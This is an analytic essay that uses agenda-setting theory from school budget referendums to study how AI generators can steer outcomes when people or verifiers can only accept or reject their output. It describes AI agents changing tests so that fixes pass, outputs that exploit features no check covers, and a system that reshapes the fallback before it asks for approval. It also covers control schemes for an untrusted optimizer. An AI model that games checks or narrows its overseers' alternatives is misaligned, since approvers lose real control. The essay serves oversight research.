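# Agenda-setting power when others can only accept or reject, and its application to AI generators

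## The proposer, the approver and the fallback

Agenda-setting power is influence over a decision that comes from choosing which options come up for decision. Political scientists have studied it mainly in legislatures and referendums, where one body writes a bill or a budget and another can only vote for or against it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) built the standard model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They concluded that officials with the sole right to put a budget to the voters can often obtain more spending than most voters want, even though every budget needs a majority. The same division of labour now occurs when an AI system writes a program, a proof or a plan and a person or a mechanical checker accepts or rejects it.

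### A school budget and a program

In most New York State school districts, residents vote on the school budget every May. Under the New York State Senate's *Vote on school district budgets*, a section of the state's Education Law, the school board prepares one proposed budget and presents it at a public hearing before residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, the board may hold one more vote that year, on the same budget or a revised one. If that vote also fails, the board must adopt a contingency budget. Under the New York State Senate's *Levy of tax for certain purposes without vote; contingency budget* (2019), the tax levy in that budget (the total the district raises from local taxpayers) may not exceed the previous year's.

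WAMC's *New Lebanon parents frustrated by ongoing uncertainty after failed school budget vote* (2026), a local radio report, describes one such vote. In May 2026 the school board in New Lebanon, a town of about 2,500 people, proposed a budget of just over $16 million, with a 6 percent rise in the levy. The state's formula allowed the district a 4.3 percent rise, and anything higher needed 60 percent of the vote. The budget got 58.8 percent and failed, by seven votes according to one parent. A resident who preferred a 5 percent rise could not vote for it, because the ballot offered only 6 percent or whatever would follow a defeat.

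An AI system that writes software can play the same role as the board. An engineer asks for a routine that sorts customer records, the system returns a program, and the engineer adds it to the company's code or rejects it. Engineers can rewrite what they receive, but they often lack the time or knowledge, which leaves them in the same position as the New Lebanon voter.

Sometimes the judge is also a machine. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and all the proofs that the code is correct. The designers assume that any agent may be wrong or may game its objective. One safeguard is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Its small trusted core checks every theorem and can reject a proof, but it does not help write a better one.

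### The parts of the arrangement

The **proposer**, or agenda setter, writes the option, as the school board or the AI generator does. The **approver**, such as the residents or the engineer, may accept or reject the option but not write one. An approver that applies a fixed test and returns pass or fail, as the core of the proof assistant does, is a **verifier**. The **fallback**, which political scientists also call the status quo or the reversion point, is what happens if the proposal fails. In New York, it is the contingency budget. For a program, it may be continuing to run the old version, doing a week of work by hand, or leaving the task undone.

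A line from 0 to 1, where each point is a possible outcome, can show how these parts interact. In the school case, 0 could be last year's levy and 1 the higher levy the board would choose if it needed nobody's consent. A party's **ideal point** is the outcome it likes best, and it likes other outcomes less the further they are from that point in either direction. Suppose the fallback is at 0, the approver's ideal point is at 0.4 and the proposer's is at 1.

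The approver's ideal is 0.4 from the fallback, so the approver prefers any proposal less than 0.4 from that ideal, that is, any proposal between 0 and 0.8, to the fallback. The proposals that the approver would pass rather than take the fallback are called the **acceptance set**. The set includes 0.8, where the approver is exactly as well off as at 0, because Romer and Rosenthal count a tie as a yes. A proposer who knows this offers 0.8, the acceptable point nearest to 1, and gets it.

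If the approver had written the option, the outcome would have been 0.4. **Proposer power** is how far the outcome moves from the approver's ideal towards the proposer's because the proposer chooses the option. Here it is 0.4, two thirds of the distance between the two ideals.

The model also applies outside school budgets. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) use the same line, with the proposer at 1 and the status quo at 0, and mention legislatures that send bills to a president, search committees that put forward candidates, and company boards that need their shareholders' consent. For an AI generator, "ideal point" means the kind of output the system tends to produce when it doesn't have to pass a test. The system need not want anything, since this tendency can come from its training data, its developer's choices or an objective that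 it pursues.

When the approver is a crowd, the mark at 0.4 belongs to the voter whose yes completes the required share. In New Lebanon, the board already had the support of the resident in the middle, but the 60 percent rule made a more reluctant resident the deciding voter. Romer and Rosenthal add that if voters differ in how much they dislike the fallback and how steeply their liking falls off, the deciding voter can change as the fallback changes.

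*The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 1990), a review of the work that followed, lists what a prediction requires besides the two parties' preferences: the rules of the process, whether voters look ahead, and who knows what. The line above uses the simplest assumption for each. There is one proposal and one vote, the approver simply picks the better of the two outcomes, and the proposer knows where the approver stands.

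### Proposing, vetoing and withholding

Discussions of "control over the agenda" tend to conflate three powers: proposing, or setting the content of an option; vetoing, or rejecting an option already put forward; and withholding, or preventing any option on a subject from coming to a decision.

Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, separate the three in their account of committees in the United States Congress. They call a committee's refusal to send a bill to the full chamber gatekeeping, or a veto before the fact. In 1885, Woodrow Wilson called the committees "dim dungeons of silence" for this reason. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee with a petition of 218 signatures, but bills freed this way have almost never become law.

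Withholding a proposal can only preserve the fallback. Suppose the fallback were at 0.7 on the line instead of 0. The approver would vote to move down to 0.4, but the proposer prefers 0.7 to anything the approver would accept instead, so it proposes nothing and 0.7 stands. The approver's veto is useless here because there is no proposal to reject.

A party with the sole right to propose can always withhold a proposal. Going first gives a party much less power if others can rewrite the proposal afterwards. Shepsle and Weingast compare voting under a closed rule, which forbids amendments, with voting under an open rule, which allows them. They argue that under an open rule, a committee has little control over a bill once it lets the bill out, unless it also has a veto at a later stage. They locate that veto in the conference where the two chambers settle their differences over a bill, and they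 think it explains why the chambers defer to committees earlier on. One body may therefore hold the powers to propose, withhold and veto, or the rules may divide them. For example, a New York school board can propose and withhold, and its residents can veto.

An AI system can also withhold options, without any formal right to do so. If it knows two ways to repair a fault and presents only one, the engineer who approves that repair has made no decision about the other. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, include this sort of influence in what they call "AI agenda control".

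### Why a veto falls short of control

A veto lets an approver who understands the proposal avoid ending up worse off than under the fallback, but it doesn't give the approver full control. The approver can only choose between the fallback and the point the proposer picked. On the line, the approver who wants 0.4 can have 0.8 or 0, and gains nothing by refusing 0.8 because 0 is just as far from 0.4. Romer and Rosenthal describe voters in this position. Nobody else offers a substitute, so the voters cannot hold out for the budget they want.

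A yes vote is therefore weak evidence of what the approver wanted. New York voters passed 645 school budgets in May 2026 and defeated 29, according to NYSUT's *95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (2026), a count by the state's teachers' union. The passage rate would be about that high whether boards asked for what residents want or for slightly less than the amount residents would reject.

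The margin of victory is only limited evidence of what a board wants. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, a study of school votes in Oregon, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) point out that a board which wanted the largest possible budget and knew its voters perfectly would win by a very small margin. A board that cannot foresee who will turn out may aim for a different share of the vote, so a comfortable win does not rule out a board that wants the largest budget it can get. Whether budgets change when the fallback changes is better evidence, because the fallback should make no difference under open competition between proposals.

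A proposer can have this power without acting in bad faith. Romer and Rosenthal's typical proposer is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe that the community needs more schooling than it would choose for itself. Proposer power is the distance between the outcome and the approver's ideal, so it can be large even when everyone gains. Every proposal strictly between 0 and 0.8 leaves the approver better off than the fallback does, and a proposer may bring ideas that the approver would never have had. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that AI advice can improve poor decisions and show people alternatives they would not otherwise have considered.

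### Two sources of the power

One source of the proposer's power is a fallback that the approver likes less than the proposal. The worse the fallback, the more the approver will put up with to avoid it. In many Oregon school districts, Ladha and colleagues report, the spending that state law allowed without a vote was too low to run the schools, and in some districts a failed vote closed the schools for several months. Oregon later replaced this rule with a "safety net" that guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the change sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. An engineer who has a deadline tomorrow and no alternative to an AI's draft is somewhat like a voter under the old Oregon rule, while one whose existing program works well enough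 can reject the draft without losing much.

The other source is whatever the approver does not check. A test for the sorting routine might confirm that the records come out in the right order but not check how long the program takes, whether another engineer could understand it, or whether it also copies the records somewhere else. Many different programs would pass, and the generator's tendencies determine which one the engineer receives. On an unchecked feature, the acceptance set is the whole line, so the outcome is 1, the proposer's ideal. A bad fallback alone moved it only to 0.8. Even the strict system in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* has this gap, because its certificates hold only relative to a specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. People review each specification before it is fixed, but they can approve a wrong one.

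Each source needs its own remedy. A better fallback doesn't help when nobody looks at a feature, and a complete inspection doesn't help an approver who can't refuse because the fallback is too bad. A bad fallback doesn't make a verifier more lenient, because its test stays the same whatever the consequences of refusal. But it can still influence the people who maintain the test, who may loosen it when too little passes.

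The two sources can also reinforce each other. Ladha and colleagues estimated that Oregon's voters overlooked part of their schools' state aid, and that this raised spending considerably. Voters who missed the aid underestimated the total budget and thought the fallback was poorer than it was. Haste has a similar effect on people who review AI output. *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns that under pressure or in high volume, supervision can become a rubber stamp while the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. A feature that reviewers are supposed to check but only skim counts as unchecked.

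### Second attempts and rival proposers

The calculation that gave 0.8 assumed one proposer with a single attempt. Real proposers can usually try again, and it is hard to say in advance whom that helps. In 2025 New Lebanon's voters rejected a 15 percent rise in the levy. The board then cut several teaching posts, asked for 9 percent and won. After the defeat of May 2026 the board proposed a revised budget, which passed in June (NYSUT, 2026). Voting no seems to have helped, at least for residents who wanted a lower tax. But a board that knows it will have a second vote can risk asking for too much in the first, and Ladha and colleagues describe a model in which the proposer's best plan is to make a series of shrinking requests.

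Approvers can also plan ahead. Ali and colleagues observe that an approver who expects a better offer has reason to reject a tolerable one, and that the proposer learns something about what will pass from each rejection. New York stops the exchange after two votes. An AI generator can often produce another draft within minutes and can keep doing so unless someone sets a limit.

Other people may also be able to propose. Romer and Rosenthal ended their 1978 paper with this case, leaving open whether competition for the right to propose would bring spending to the level that the middle voter prefers or whether some of the monopoly power would survive. New York's law allows a little of this competition, since residents may put their own propositions to a vote, but the board still writes the budget. An engineer can create competition more easily, by giving the same task to a second AI system and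 comparing the results. This helps less if the two systems behave similarly, because generators that lean the same way on an unchecked feature will produce much the same program.

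## One proposal, one vote: why a bad fallback strengthens the proposer

In the running case, the proposer gets 0.8 because the fallback is 0. If only the fallback changes, the outcome usually moves in the opposite direction, so a worse fallback brings the outcome closer to what the proposer wants. Romer and Rosenthal proved a version of this for a whole electorate, using a deliberately simple model.

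### The setter's problem

In the model, voters decide how much to spend on one public good, such as schooling, and a known tax rule sets each voter's share of the cost. Each voter has an ideal budget. Everyone votes, nobody trades votes across issues, and there is only one ballot. The proposer, called the setter, knows what every voter wants. The law fixes the fallback, and the setter cannot change it.

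The setter wants the largest budget that can pass. Romer and Rosenthal took this motive from the economist William Niskanen's account of bureaucrats, and they granted that real officials need not be budget-maximisers. The result is much the same for a setter with a definite ideal, like the proposer at 1, except that this setter stops at the ideal whenever voters would have passed something bigger.

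So the setter looks for the largest budget that at least half the voters like as well as the fallback. If the fallback already gives the middle voter as much spending as that voter wants, or more, no increase can win a majority and the setter leaves the fallback in place. If the fallback is below the middle voter's ideal, lowering it further either raises the approved budget or leaves it unchanged.

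Suppose the fallback is $600 per pupil, the setter proposes $1,000, and a voter prefers $1,000. Suppose also that the voter has one ideal budget and likes budgets less as they move away from it in either direction. The middle of any three budgets can then never be the voter's least favorite. If the fallback drops to $400, the voter still likes $600 less than $1,000, so $400 must be the least favorite of the three, and the voter still votes yes. The same is true of every other yes voter, so any budget above $600 that passed against the old fallback also passes against $400, and a larger one may pass too.

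A large majority of voters may therefore be better off if the board can levy some tax without their approval than if it needs their approval for every dollar, a result Romer and Rosenthal called seemingly perverse. A board that must ask for everything can make voters choose between its budget and no schools at all, but it loses that threat if it can already raise enough to keep the schools open. Voters can then refuse its larger requests without much fear.

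### The formula and three fallbacks

When there is one approver and the options lie on a line, the result reduces to a short formula. Let the approver's ideal, *v*, lie between the fallback, *q*, and the proposer's ideal, 1. Assume that the approver cares only about how far an outcome is from *v*, not in which direction.

The fallback is *v* − *q* away from the approver's ideal. The approver passes any proposal that is no further away than that, which means any proposal from *q* up to *v* + (*v* − *q*), or 2*v* − *q*. The upper limit is the mirror image of the fallback on the other side of the approver's ideal. The proposer wants to get as close to 1 as it can, and so

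outcome = the smaller of 1 and 2*v* − *q*.

Ali and colleagues use the version with a fallback of 0 as a benchmark. A proposer who knows the approver's ideal, *v*, gets 2*v* if *v* is below one half and 1 if it is above.

Here is the formula for an approver at 0.4 with three different fallbacks. In the school case, a fallback of −0.2 would be a levy lower than last year's.

| Fallback | Acceptance set | Outcome | Approver's distance from ideal at the fallback | Approver's distance from ideal at the outcome |
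|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 to 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The proposer's and the approver's preferences stay the same from row to row. Only the consequence of a no vote changes, and this raises proposer power from 0.1 to 0.6. Until the outcome reaches 1, any worsening of the fallback moves the outcome towards the proposer by the same amount.

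With the fallback at 0.3, 0 or −0.2, the approver ends exactly as far from its ideal of 0.4 as a refusal would have left it, so the proposer takes the whole benefit of the agreement. At −0.2, the approver would accept proposals as high as 1, which is the proposer's own ideal, so a still worse fallback gives the proposer nothing more to gain. At −0.4, for example, the approver would accept proposals as high as 1.2, but the proposer only wants 1. The approver then ends 0.2 closer to its ideal than the fallback would have left it, because of the proposer's preference and not because of the veto.

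These sizes assume that the approver minds excess and shortfall equally. An approver who minds excess twice as much as shortfall would accept nothing above 0.6 in the main case, while one who minds it half as much would accept proposals above 1. In both cases, a worse fallback still widens the acceptance set. Romer and Rosenthal's proof supports this widening but not the exact sizes, because it assumes only that the approver has an ideal point on the line and likes proposals less the further they are from it on either side.

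### A rusting bridge and a budget that starts from zero

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the result with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Building the new bridge, which a special tax would fund, means destroying the old one. The town has three voters, who for simplicity agree about how useful the old bridge is. The department asks for as much as a majority will approve.

If the old bridge is nearly useless, voters will approve a replacement so expensive that all three of them would rather have a cheaper one on the same tax terms, but nobody puts the cheaper one on the ballot. As the old bridge gets better, voters approve less spending, and beyond a certain quality they approve no replacement.

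An ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts the loss of the old bridge as a cost, which affects whether to build a new one. If building is worthwhile, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition, so the link between a bad old bridge and a big new one comes entirely from control of the agenda. That control could also tempt a department to let the old bridge rust to improve its bargaining position, but the model excludes this by assumption.

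The department's monopoly on proposals always gets the town to a decision. If anyone could propose anything, then for some conditions of the old bridge, every option would lose a vote to some other option, and majorities would keep replacing one option with another. Romer and Rosenthal count reaching a decision as a real advantage of the monopoly, at least for people who value having the matter settled.

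They then turned to a 1976 bill before the United States Congress, the Government Economy and Spending Reform Act, which proposed a "zero-base" review of federal programmes at least every five years. Agencies would have to justify their whole budgets, not just the increases. The aim was to end programmes that were no longer useful. Most critics complained about the amount of reviewing.

Romer and Rosenthal warned that a starting point of zero might instead give the agency more power over programmes that most legislators would never let go to zero. Committees swamped with reviews would have to choose between the agency's figure and nothing. Lowering the fallback from last year's budget of 0.3 to 0 raises the agency's proposal under the formula from 0.5 to 0.8. They noted that their warning went beyond their formal model. It also depends on agencies keeping control of the proposals. If legislators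 who want to spend less help write the budget, the low starting point adds much less to the agency's power.

### Oregon's accident of 1916

Testing the model requires similar places with different fallbacks that don't depend on what people currently want to spend. Oregon came close to meeting these conditions. State law let a school district levy a certain amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending plus 6 percent growth for every year since. A district with a tax base of zero in 1916 still had zero in the 1970s, however much its population had grown, and its board could not change that. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out in 1978 that if the setter model was right, districts with a low base should spend more.

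The first estimates to include the fallback came out in 1982. According to Ladha and colleagues, they explained district spending significantly better than the standard approach, which assumes that the middle voter gets what they want. Ladha and colleagues then studied 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated how much each district would want to spend given its incomes, the number of pupils per family and the cost to a typical household of an extra dollar per pupil, then checked whether the fallback had any further effect.

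They estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Boards with a fallback just under this line proposed 14.3 percent more than boards just over it. A jump at that point makes sense if boards gain power from the threat of closure, because once a failed vote would close the schools, lowering the fallback further does not add to the threat.

Above the line, the same estimates do not fit the simple formula, which implies that proposals should keep falling as the fallback rises. Instead, a fallback 10 percent higher went with a proposal nearly 2 percent higher, although the estimate is only about twice its standard error. One possible reason is uncertain turnout. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) extends the model to a setter who does not know who will vote, and the theory then no longer predicts whether a higher fallback raises or lowers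 the proposal. Another is that districts that spent heavily in 1916 may still have voters who favor school spending, in which case the old figure was not as accidental as the test requires. The Oregon data therefore give much stronger support to the claim that a disastrous fallback helps the proposer than to the claim that proposals fall steadily as the fallback rises.

The fallback that mattered was the one voters believed in. The state aid they overlooked averaged about $229 per pupil, and Ladha and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that people voted as though none of it existed. Fully aware voters would have known that nearly every district was above the $211 line. Many voters apparently thought a no vote would close schools that could in fact have opened.

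Suppose the true fallback on the line is 0.3, but the approver believes it is 0. The proposer can now get 0.8 accepted instead of 0.5. The approver ends up 0.4 from its ideal, although refusing would have left it only 0.1 away. A veto protects people from ending up worse off than under the fallback only if they know what the fallback is.

The evidence is also against the assumption that the setter has full information. A setter that knew its voters perfectly would never lose, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote. The boards' misjudgements seem to have been modest. At the average proposal of $957 per pupil, a typical error would have put the figure at $917 or $1,000. But even a small error could lose the vote, since asking for $50 too much in an average district cut the expected yes vote from 53.5 percent to 44.6 percent.

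Oregon's "safety net," a change to a statewide rule that Corcoran and colleagues studied, raised the fallback from 1987 to 1990. Lasting differences in taste between towns are therefore a less likely explanation for the boards' weaker threat than they would be in a comparison between districts.

### Setters who want less than the maximum

Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, examined whether New York school boards want the largest budget they can get. They estimated spending and voting together for 544 districts in the 1975–76 school year, 142 of which lost their first vote. Vote shares help test this because they should be close to 50 percent in rich and poor districts alike if every board asks for as much as voters will accept.

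Large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while proposals in small districts stayed closer to what the middle voter seemed to want. Romer and colleagues had expected to find ambitious officials in large districts, but acknowledged that size could also be a proxy for other factors, such as more varied opinions among voters.

The fallback matters less when the proposer's ideal is less extreme. If that ideal were 0.5 instead of 1, the outcome would be 0.5 for every fallback in the table, since 0.5 lies within all three acceptance sets. A bad fallback widens the range of proposals that can pass, but how much of that range the proposer uses depends on its ideal. This is one reason to be cautious about applying the model directly to politics. Rosenthal, reviewing the research in 1990, wrote that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

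### Approvers who refuse a bad deal

In every row of the table the approver votes yes despite gaining nothing from the agreement, but people often refuse such offers. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but in laboratory experiments many people turn down small shares, and proposers tend to offer a good deal more than the minimum.

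The running case has the same structure. Each party's gain is how much closer the proposal is to its ideal than the fallback is. A proposal of 0.4 gives each party a gain of 0.4. A proposal of 0.6 gives the proposer 0.6 and the approver 0.2, and 0.8 gives the proposer 0.8 and the approver nothing. The gains add up to 0.8 each time, so choosing a proposal between 0.4 and 0.8 means choosing how to divide 0.8. The approver's ideal, 0.4, divides it evenly. Romer and Rosenthal predict a proposal of 0.8, which gives the proposer everything, and this is the kind of offer that responders in the laboratory are most likely to reject.

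Suppose the approver refuses any deal that gives it less than a quarter of the total. The proposer can then get no more than 0.6 in the main case, and its power falls from 0.4 to 0.2. With a fallback of 0.3 the outcome becomes 0.45, and with −0.2 it becomes 0.7. Insisting on a fair share halves the proposer's power in all three cases, but a worse fallback still raises it. (The arithmetic treats a unit of distance as worth the same to both parties. Nothing in the model requires that, and people judging fairness may see it differently.)

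Experiments with a voting body support the same conclusion. *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller, 1983) tested Niskanen's idea that an agency with a monopoly on proposals can impose its favourite among all the options that the legislature prefers to the status quo. The agenda monopolists in the experiments could not do this. Their monopoly let them bargain with the voters, but the voters did not accept every proposal that was better for them than the status quo.

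The figure 2*v* − *q* is therefore better read as the proposer's maximum than as a forecast. How far the outcome falls below it probably depends on the setting. A responder in the ultimatum game knows the size of the sum and can see that an offer is small. Oregon's voters did not know about the state aid, so they could not see that the division was unfair and resent it. Having many voters may instead push the outcome further below the maximum. One ballot rarely decides a referendum, so an irritated voter can vote no with almost no effect on the result, whereas a lone approver who refuses has to live with the consequences. A verifier has no sense of fairness and accepts any output that passes its test, however lopsided the deal.

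### What the approver has left after rejecting an AI's work

A New York statute sets what happens if voters reject a proposal, but the fallback when an engineer rejects an AI system's program is usually unwritten and varies by task. The model predicts that the same engineer, using the same system, will accept a program much further from what they want when the company's website is down than when they could keep a working routine.

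Often the fallback is to do the work oneself. An engineer who writes the program by hand can get exactly what she wants, 0.4, but it takes time and effort. Suppose she dislikes this effort as much as a result that misses her ideal by some distance *c*. Then refusing is worth the same to her as a fallback at 0.4 − *c*, and the formula simplifies to an outcome of 0.4 + *c*, up to a maximum of 1. The more she dislikes doing the work herself, the further the proposer can move the outcome from her ideal, until it reaches that maximum.

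If she could easily write the program herself and *c* is 0.1, she will reject any program that misses her ideal by more than 0.1. Suppose she then relies on the system for a few years and gets out of practice. Writing the program herself would now take days of relearning, so *c* rises to 0.4 and she accepts a program at 0.8. When *c* reaches 0.6 she accepts 1, which is what the system tends to produce when nobody constrains it. The system, her tastes and her right to refuse have not changed. Each approval was sensible, because each program was at least as good for her as the alternative she had at the time.

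A company's fallback can worsen in a similar way even if no individual loses a skill. That fallback includes the staff who know how to do the job and the records that explain how the old system works. If the company lets those go because the AI does the work well, *c* goes up for everyone who later has to approve the AI's output. The company sees the savings in its accounts straight away, but it may not notice its weaker bargaining position until it wants to reject a proposal.

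An approver who no longer does the work may also lose track of what would happen if she refused. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, analysed a setter who alone knows for certain what will follow a failed vote. Voters can then learn something about the fallback from the proposal, and the setter takes this into account when choosing what to propose. An AI system can be in a comparable position if it has read the entire code base and the engineer has not. When it returns a complicated repair, she may conclude that the problem is serious and that leaving it alone would be dangerous. She may be right, but if she is wrong, she is in the position of the Oregon voters who believed that the schools would close, and she can end up with something worse than leaving the code alone.

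In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter cannot change the fallback, but an AI system that acts on files and databases sometimes can. Suppose it has already moved half of a company's customer records to a new format when it asks for approval to move the rest. Rejecting the plan would now leave the records split between two incompatible formats instead of all in the old one. That may be worse than having them all in either format, which widens the set of plans the approver will accept. The system may have caused this unintentionally, by asking too late.

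Working on a copy avoids the problem, because a user who rejects the result loses only the copy. Keeping the last working version of a program ready to run protects an engineer in roughly the way the safety net protected Oregon's voters. Deleting the old version before asking for a complete rewrite leaves the engineer without that fallback, much like the zero-base budget.

A good fallback matters less if the system already tends to produce what the approver wants, as the small New York districts suggest. With a generator whose tendency is 0.5, an engineer gets 0.5 whether her fallback is 0.3 or −0.2, so she may reasonably see no point in staying in practice. But if the company replaces the system with a version whose tendency is 1, the engineer with the fallback at −0.2 gets 1, while the one with the fallback at 0.3 still gets 0.5 because she would refuse anything further from what she wants.

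## The choices a check leaves open

An engineer with a good fallback can refuse a poor program only if she notices that it is poor. If she relies on a test instead of reading the program, her fallback does not protect her from flaws in the features the test does not check.

### One feature tested, one untested

Suppose she cares about two features of the sorting routine. One is how much it relies on outside packages, which someone at the company will have to keep up to date. The other is how elaborate it is, from a bare script to a program with options for cases nobody has raised. Each feature is scored from 0 to 1. She would like 0.4 on both, the AI system tends to produce 1 on both, and the old script she would otherwise keep is at 0 on both. Her dissatisfaction is the straight-line distance from her ideal on a chart with one feature on each axis.

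If she judges both features herself, the setter model applies. The old script is 0.57 from her ideal, so she accepts any program at most that far away. Of these programs, the one closest to what the system tends to produce is at 0.8 on both features.

If a verifier judges instead, it might count the packages and pass any program at 0.5 or below, however elaborate. If the company installs whatever passes, the system delivers 0.5 on packages and 1 on elaborateness.

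| Fallback on both features | Outcome when she judges both | Distance from her ideal | Outcome when a test covers packages only | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.61 |
| −0.2 | 1 and 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.61 |

The package count gives the same program in every row. That helps her in the last row, where the old script is so bad that she would have accepted 1 on both features. In the other two rows she ends up further from her ideal than if she had kept the script. This cannot happen in the setter model, where she sees the whole proposal. With a partial test, the outcome on elaborateness goes all the way to 1 even though nobody decides to give way on it.

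Tightening the package limit from 0.5 to 0.4 would give her exactly what she wants on packages and change nothing else.

### What software checks cover

Software teams usually run several checks that cover different things. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes four for a patch, a small change that repairs a security flaw. Building the program shows whether the code still fits together. Running the input that used to crash the program shows whether it still crashes. The project's older tests show whether its earlier functions still work. The tests developers wrote for their own repair show whether the patch behaves as they intended on inputs close to the one that caused the crash. A patch could pass the first three checks and still mishandle those nearby inputs.

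Even a fix that comes with tests may leave its main purpose untested. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that AI coding agents wrote for performance problems. The agents changed tests in more than a third of the fixes, but only one fix in nine included a test of performance. The researchers measured 30 fixes that projects had accepted, and found that 18 delivered the intended improvement and 9 made no significant difference or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with an accepted fix also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked. The sample is small, but it shows approvers accepting fixes without a check on the improvement they were meant to make.

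A generator's habits can determine features that nobody tests. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) found that some patches by language models handle the reported case but keep code that the official patch deletes. It also includes tests that read the source file and fail if the unwanted code remains, so they check for the deletion. But someone has to think of the feature first, just as someone has to put it in the specification for a formal proof.

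### When an open choice gives the proposer power

A choice the check leaves open gives the proposer power only when more than one output passes, the passing outputs differ in a way the proposer cares about, and that difference affects the approver.

If the task is to multiply two numbers and the verifier checks every digit, only one answer passes, so the generator has nothing to choose. A generator with no leaning toward one kind of answer also lacks agenda-setting power. If its programs were too bare as often as they were too elaborate, the engineer would still dislike some of them, but they would not be consistently skewed in one direction.

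*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a case in which the difference hardly affects the approver. An AI system called CryptoProver wrote machine-checked proofs for two cryptographic libraries, which are collections of code for encryption and related tasks. People had already written the statements it had to prove, and it could not change the code that runs. Its proofs had a different structure from the human-written ones, because the check fixed only what they had to establish. Someone who only uses the libraries gets the same program either way, but someone who has to revise the proofs later may care a good deal about their structure. Whether the freedom to choose that structure amounts to power therefore depends on who the approver is.

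### Counting the freedom in bits

One way to measure how much a check leaves open is to count the outputs that pass and take the base-2 logarithm. This gives a number of bits, each equivalent to one yes-or-no choice. If only one output passes, the check leaves 0 bits open. Two passing outputs correspond to 1 bit, 1,024 to 10 bits, and a trillion to about 40. Adding a second test that half of the passing outputs also pass removes 1 bit, and adding one that only 1 in 1,000 of them pass removes about 10.

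The count doesn't measure how much any of these choices matters. A program with 20 variables and four equally clear names for each has 4^20 possible versions, about 1.1 trillion, so the names alone account for 40 bits, and the engineer might not care about any of them. She might care very much whether the routine deletes its working copy of the customer records or leaves it on a shared disk, but that choice accounts for only 1 bit.

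On the line, too, the number of outputs that pass doesn't determine how far the proposer can move the outcome. Suppose the approver's ideal is 0.4. If a trillion outputs pass and all of them lie between 0.39 and 0.41, the proposer has about 40 bits of freedom but can move the outcome at most 0.01 from that ideal. If only two pass, one at 0.4 and one at 1, the proposer has one bit of freedom but can move the outcome by 0.6.

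To estimate risk from a number of bits, an approver also needs to know how common bad outputs are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a proof that keeping the highest-scoring of *n* drafts shifts a system's behaviour by at most log *n*, on a scale that measures how far two probability distributions differ. For 1,000 drafts, that limit is about 10 bits. A batch of 1,000 will almost certainly include a flaw that occurs in one draft in ten, but only about one batch in a million will include a flaw that occurs in one draft in a billion.

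### Rejecting most passing outputs at random

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) relies on the rarity of dangerous outputs to limit the choices of a proposer that the approver does not trust. Fischer imagines a system capable enough to find an output that passes almost any test. The user can confirm that the output passes, but not that the system chose it for that reason alone. Some passing outputs may be dangerous because they also serve another goal. Fischer argues that these must be a tiny share of all passing outputs, since few would also serve a second, demanding goal.

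The approver therefore rejects most passing outputs at random. She picks a large number *m* and a random rule that gives every possible output a number from 0 to *m* − 1. An output counts only if it passes the original test and its number is 0, and each output has a 1/*m* chance of being numbered 0. The generator knows the rule and has to find an output that meets both requirements. The verifier can easily check whether it does.

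Suppose a trillion outputs pass the original test, a thousand of them are dangerous, and *m* is 100 million. Each dangerous output has a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving, so the chance that any of them survives is at most a thousand times that, or 1 in 100,000. The expected number of survivors is a trillion divided by 100 million, or 10,000. Fischer also proves that the chance that nothing survives is less than *m* divided by the number of passing outputs, which here is 1 in 10,000.

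The generator's freedom falls only from about 40 bits to about 13, but the dangerous outputs are almost certainly gone.

Fischer uses hash functions, short formulas that turn a text into a number, so the rule doesn't need an impossibly long list with an entry for every possible output. The proof requires only that each output is equally likely to get any number and that any two outputs get their numbers independently. The number of random bits needed to choose a suitable formula is roughly proportional to the length of the output.

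The choice of *m* involves a trade-off, shown here for the same trillion passing outputs and thousand dangerous ones:

| *m* | Expected survivors | Chance that a dangerous output survives, at most | Chance that nothing survives, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 billion | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 |

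If nothing survives, the approver gets the fallback, so an approver with a good fallback risks less by choosing a larger *m*. The fallback therefore regains some of the importance it lost when a partial test replaced her judgement.

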